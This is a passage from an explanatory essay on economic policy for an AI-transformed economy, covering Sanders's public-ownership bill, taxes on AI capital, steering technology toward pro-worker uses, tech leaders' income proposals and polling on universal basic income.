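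Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. OpenAI's offer depends partly on whether its competitors join, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

Anthropic seems to like public ownership as a policy more than it likes this deal. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out". Yet Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as Sanders's summary of the bill points out. According to Axios, it has also argued for capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

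### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they grow. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. A strict safety rule could quickly wipe out some of that value. While OpenAI was discussing a government stake, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation.

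The federal government already has some of this conflict of interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent and so benefits when AI companies earn more. A 5 percent stake would add only modestly to the conflict, but a 50 percent stake would make it much more serious. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue them, but Congress could rescue them with other money, and voters who expected a yearly check might want it to.

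Ownership could also give the state more power over citizens. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, warned that it would speed up the merging of government with companies and risk creating a surveillance system like a social credit score, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A government with half the seats on the board would find it easier to ask for users' conversations or to influence what a chatbot tells users about an election.

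Sanders's bill has some protection against this. One commissioner must be an expert on privacy, no more than four of the seven can belong to the same party, and the president can remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the president would choose every commissioner from a list written by the Senate majority leader or the speaker of the House. A party that held the White House and both chambers could pick all seven, including the three who aren't members.

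In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". This reply has some merit, because founders and investors now make most of these decisions in private, and a published voting record would at least give citizens something to campaign about. Such a record would help most in a country whose elections and courts already worked well, which is again Norway's situation.

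### Would the public's share last?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital protects people for long. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he compares people who own shares before AI takes off to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats kept their estates, but factory owners grew rich so much faster that the estates mattered less and less. When growth is fast, most wealth is new and goes to whoever builds or controls the new companies.

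A fund's share of the AI industry can shrink quickly even while its holdings gain value. Suppose a fund owns a 50 percent stake in today's AI companies, which grow by 5 percent a year, while new competitors make the industry as a whole grow by 20 percent a year. After ten years, the fund's holdings would be worth over 60 percent more, but its share of the industry would have fallen from 50 percent to about 13. A 5 percent stake would shrink to 1.3 percent. Recipients would be richer but have much less influence over AI.

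Sanders's bill handles this better than a single donation of shares would. The tax would apply to each new company once its AI sales passed $200 million. The fund would also get a matching number of shares whenever a company issued more. The bill would treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as American for tax purposes. That rule would do less about researchers who founded the next company in another country, and critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore.

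Millidge also objects that owners have to trust managers whose work they can't follow, a problem that no tax can fix. As AI systems take over management, human owners may end up approving decisions they don't understand. Seven commissioners with half the votes could dismiss a board, but they would probably have to ask an AI to know when they should.

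## Should governments share the gains, or keep human work valuable?

Cash payments and public funds compensate people after they lose their jobs. Some economists would rather intervene earlier through steering, which means using policy to favor AI that makes human work more valuable over AI that replaces it. If steering worked, people would keep both their wages and the leverage that comes from being needed. How much a government should rely on steering depends mostly on how long human work can stay valuable.

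### When the winners can pay the losers

Economists often say that new technology makes everybody better off. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that it only makes this possible. (Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Joseph Stiglitz, of Columbia, won the Nobel Prize in 2001.)

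Suppose an AI system costs a worker $40 a day in wages and earns its owner an extra $60. The economy gains $20, so the company installs the system. If the government can move money at no cost, it can take $50 from the owner and give it to the worker, and both end up $10 ahead.

In practice, taxes discourage some investment, and people find ways to avoid them. If every dollar that reaches the worker costs the owner $1.60, making up the $40 loss takes $64, which is more than the owner gained. The worker then has good reason to oppose the system. Korinek and Stiglitz say the same of the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted automation two centuries ago.

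They think governments could probably afford the compensation but might not pay it. Unlike factory owners, the owners of sufficiently smart machines wouldn't need educated workers, and they could use their wealth to fight redistribution.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a more hopeful model, in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. Taxing the wages of those who gain can compensate those who lose and leave everyone better off. But this stops working if AI can eventually replace the workers who gained, too.

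### When steering beats a check

When transfers are expensive, a government may do better to influence which technologies companies build. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), in *Steering Technological Progress*, imagine a planner who can't move money between people at all but can tax or subsidize technologies. The best tax is:

τ = −Σₕ (∂wₕ/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓₕ)

A is how far the technology advances, and wₕ is what the economy pays for an input h, such as labor or capital. ℓₕ is how much of that input a person supplies, and u′ is how much an extra dollar is worth to them, scaled to average 1. The covariance between ℓₕ and u′ is positive for labor, because people who live on wages tend to need money more, and negative for capital. A technology that cuts wages and raises profits is therefore taxed for both effects.

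In the earlier example, suppose an extra dollar is worth three times as much to the worker as to the owner. The worker's $40 loss then matters as much as a $120 loss would to the owner, who gains only $60. The planner would reject the system even though it makes the economy $20 richer. If the planner could transfer money cheaply, it would be better to accept the system and split the gain. So steering is most useful in countries with weak safety nets.

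Steering technology to keep human work valuable also becomes less useful if human labor loses most of its value. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labor, but shrink past a certain threshold, at which point governments should move toward redistribution. A tool that makes someone 20 percent more productive adds $4 to a wage of $20 an hour. If AI will do the same job for $1 an hour, the wage can't stay far above $1, and the tool adds about 20 cents.

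Korinek therefore wants to do both. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now to buy time while governments prepare other ways to share income. One is a "Seed Universal Income" that would grow automatically with income from sources other than work. An automatic formula gives politicians fewer chances to cut a payment, but Alaska's governor vetoed half of the state's dividend even though it had a formula.

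### What to tax when wages shrink

To redistribute, governments also need something to tax. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If wages are 60 percent of national income and the government takes 30 percent of them, it collects 18 percent of national income. If wages fall to 20 percent of national income, the same tax brings in only 6 percent.

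In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would first move toward taxing consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. For instance, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to taking 20 percent of wages and 20 percent of existing wealth. Even if wages disappeared, owners would still pay the tax whenever they spent their money.

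This would stop working if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything in more data centers and power plants, because little of the money would reach people who could spend it. For that later stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly. They compare the problem to deciding how much to harvest, since taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 percent. On $100 trillion of AI capital, a 4 percent tax would raise $4 trillion a year.

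Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing computing hardware in the short term, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, disagrees. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, quotes him calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money without slowing growth, whereas Johnson wants companies to automate less.

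Korinek was also an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council when that advice came out, and has since taken a job on Anthropic's economics team. Anthropic had no input into the analysis, but an AI company would prefer advice that governments should leave its hardware alone for now.

Another proposal is to tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and produce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds this the least effective way to reduce inequality, because AI software would be abundant and its share of output would fall, while computing hardware and robots would be the bottleneck. Korinek and Lockwood still see some use for a token tax if only final consumers pay it.

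The tax base hasn't collapsed yet. Haver Analytics estimates that the American labor share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but finds no further fall caused by AI up to early 2026. Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that governments shouldn't change what they tax on the assumption that labor income will decline. These figures are a reason not to rush, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

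### Acemoglu's case for keeping people useful

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize with Johnson, puts much more hope in steering technology. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by letting people do more. They argue that only technologies that create new tasks for people do this unambiguously.

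Two of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance show the difference, though both get the plane back in the air. The first gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them, so the airline no longer has to pay for years of training. The second makes a trained mechanic's experience worth more by suggesting tests, handling the paperwork, and generating realistic practice cases.

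In one real example, a Chinese delivery platform gave drivers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converted between speech and text. These drivers had been getting worse reviews than others, partly because they couldn't phone customers to get into buildings. With the chatbot, the gap closed, and they began to outperform other drivers, probably because they had more experience.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies often don't buy such tools, even when they would be good for business, because skilled workers who are hard to replace can demand higher pay. Suppose a company produces $100 of goods, pays $60 in wages and keeps $40 in profit. A machine that makes the workers replaceable lowers output to $90 but cuts wages to $45. Profit rises to $45, so the company buys the machine even though it makes the economy poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) find the same incentive in their model.

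This is a good reply to the argument that steering can't work because competition rewards full automation. Some automation is profitable only because it weakens workers, and a country could discourage it without losing output. But foreign competitors with lower wage bills could still undercut the companies that avoided it. And if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at whole jobs, companies that keep their workers will lose customers even without foreign competition.

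Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They are "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent" and think AI is too unreliable to work alone in many jobs, which makes it more useful as a collaborator. That was already a risky assumption in February 2026, and it gets riskier as AI systems become more reliable.

Steering would probably last longest in health care, which makes up about 18 percent of the American economy, and education, which makes up about 6 percent. Governments pay for much of this work and could choose tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Foreign competitors also can't easily take over a local school. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend changing a tax code that favors machines over workers, enforcing competition law, giving workers a voice in how companies use AI, and discouraging companies from taking workers' expertise without paying for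 it.

But keeping a job doesn't guarantee much freedom. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-center company in Colombia that used AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes and sent managers screenshots when someone ate at their desk. Companies that can monitor workers that closely have less reason to win their cooperation with good pay.

### Why Acemoglu opposes UBI

Acemoglu (2019), in *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*, objects first to the cost. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, nearly the whole federal budget in 2018. Howard, in *UBI*, replies that this is the gross cost. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing overall. Depending on the taxes, the net cost could be a sixth as large, roughly $650 billion.

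Acemoglu's political objection is harder to answer. He compares UBI to the Roman Empire's "bread and circuses", which rulers handed out to keep people quiet. Modern welfare states, by contrast, arose because ordinary people protested, organized and made demands. Oman's rulers expanded welfare largely to keep people quiet, as the emperors had.

But the same article says UBI could create "a new constituency to shake up the system of big-money politics". So UBI might strengthen democracy if people had fought for it, but might not if a nervous government granted it. Acemoglu also admits that UBI would be better than mass poverty.

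Acemoglu's case against UBI in the article assumed that work wasn't about to disappear. He favored wage subsidies for people on low pay, lower payroll taxes and higher minimum wages, all of which help only if employers still want to hire people. He also wanted universal health care and better unemployment benefits, which would still help people without jobs but wouldn't restore their leverage. Angelo reports in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* that Acemoglu now warns American democracy may not survive mass job losses from AI.

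Korinek and Acemoglu disagree mainly about how long people's work will stay valuable. Both would steer AI today toward keeping it valuable. Korinek also wants a replacement for wages ready in case steering stops working. Acemoglu worries that expecting a world without work makes companies more likely to build one.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to invest in tools for workers if they expect AI to replace everyone within a few years.

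### What the people building AI propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", and also predicted economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, according to Longport. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, expects AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

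Amodei has described the problem of leverage more directly than most other AI executives. He told Axios that democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", a remark Butterick quotes in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He has also admitted to being "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have accumulated, according to Fortune (2026).

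Most of Amodei's remedies would provide income. In 2025 he suggested that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models and redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, that would be about $9 per American. In his January essay, he called for progressive taxation and suggested that rich companies might someday keep paying employees "even long after they are no longer providing economic value", as Fortune reported. Those employees would depend entirely on their employer's goodwill.

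By June 2026 Amodei was proposing incentives for companies to slow job losses, and a UBI if demand for labor fell permanently. According to Fortune, taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for the UBI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would respond to 10 percent unemployment mainly with better unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, it lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing, but says the company is less certain of the right answers.

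Slowing job losses would let people keep their leverage for longer, and voting shares could give them some control. cyanbane's *soup of numbers and operations* quotes Amodei as saying that AI's biggest winners should also "give away both their wealth and their power". Checking whether they have given away their wealth is much easier than checking whether they have given away their power.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, expects something more generous than UBI. In November 2023, he told the British prime minister that there would be a "universal high income", because AI and robots would eventually do every job and make goods and services abundant. He was predicting living standards and didn't say who would make the owners share. People living on that income would also lack the voting power that Musk wants for himself at Tesla. On an October 2025 earnings call, he was reluctant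 to build a "robot army" without enough votes to keep a strong influence over it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recommended exploring UBI in a May 2017 speech at Harvard, to give people a cushion to try new things. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he criticized others in the industry who want to automate all valuable work and have humanity "live on a dole of its output". He would instead give each person a powerful AI to pursue their own goals. This addresses personal choice and, to some extent, power. But if the AI runs on Meta's computers, Meta can change it or turn it off.

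The investor Marc Andreessen rejects UBI. In an October 2023 manifesto, he wrote that it would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state", arguing that people are meant to be useful and productive. Like Acemoglu, Andreessen cares about more than consumption, but he trusts the market to keep people useful. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that automation lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend on new things, which creates new jobs. That has usually been true, but it requires that people can still do some of the new jobs better or more cheaply than AI.

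### What voters prefer

American support for a guaranteed income depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine that machines could do most human jobs, then asked about several ways to respond to that change. Later that year, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 adults about UBI for people who lose their jobs to AI, and they repeated the question in 2019. In 2020 Pew asked 11,001 adults about a specific monthly payment, without first asking them to imagine mass automation.

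| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2017 | Limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85% |
| Pew, 2017 | Guaranteed income that covers basic needs | 60% |
| Pew, 2017 | Paid national service, even if machines could do the tasks faster or cheaper | 58% |
| Gallup and Northeastern, 2017 | UBI for people who lose their jobs to AI | 48% |
| Gallup and Northeastern, 2019 | The same | 43% |
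| Pew, 2020 | $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work | 45% |

Cash and public jobs were about equally popular, but limiting the machines was far more popular than either. Many people would apparently rather keep their work than be compensated for losing it. Support for cash was lower when the question gave an amount and made clear that people who don't work would get it too, but the polls also differed in other ways.

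None of these questions offered people a share of the AI companies, but Gallup did ask UBI's supporters who should pay for it. About 80 percent wanted higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, while fewer than half were willing to pay more tax themselves. All these polls came before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how wording affects support than of how many Americans would vote for a payment now.
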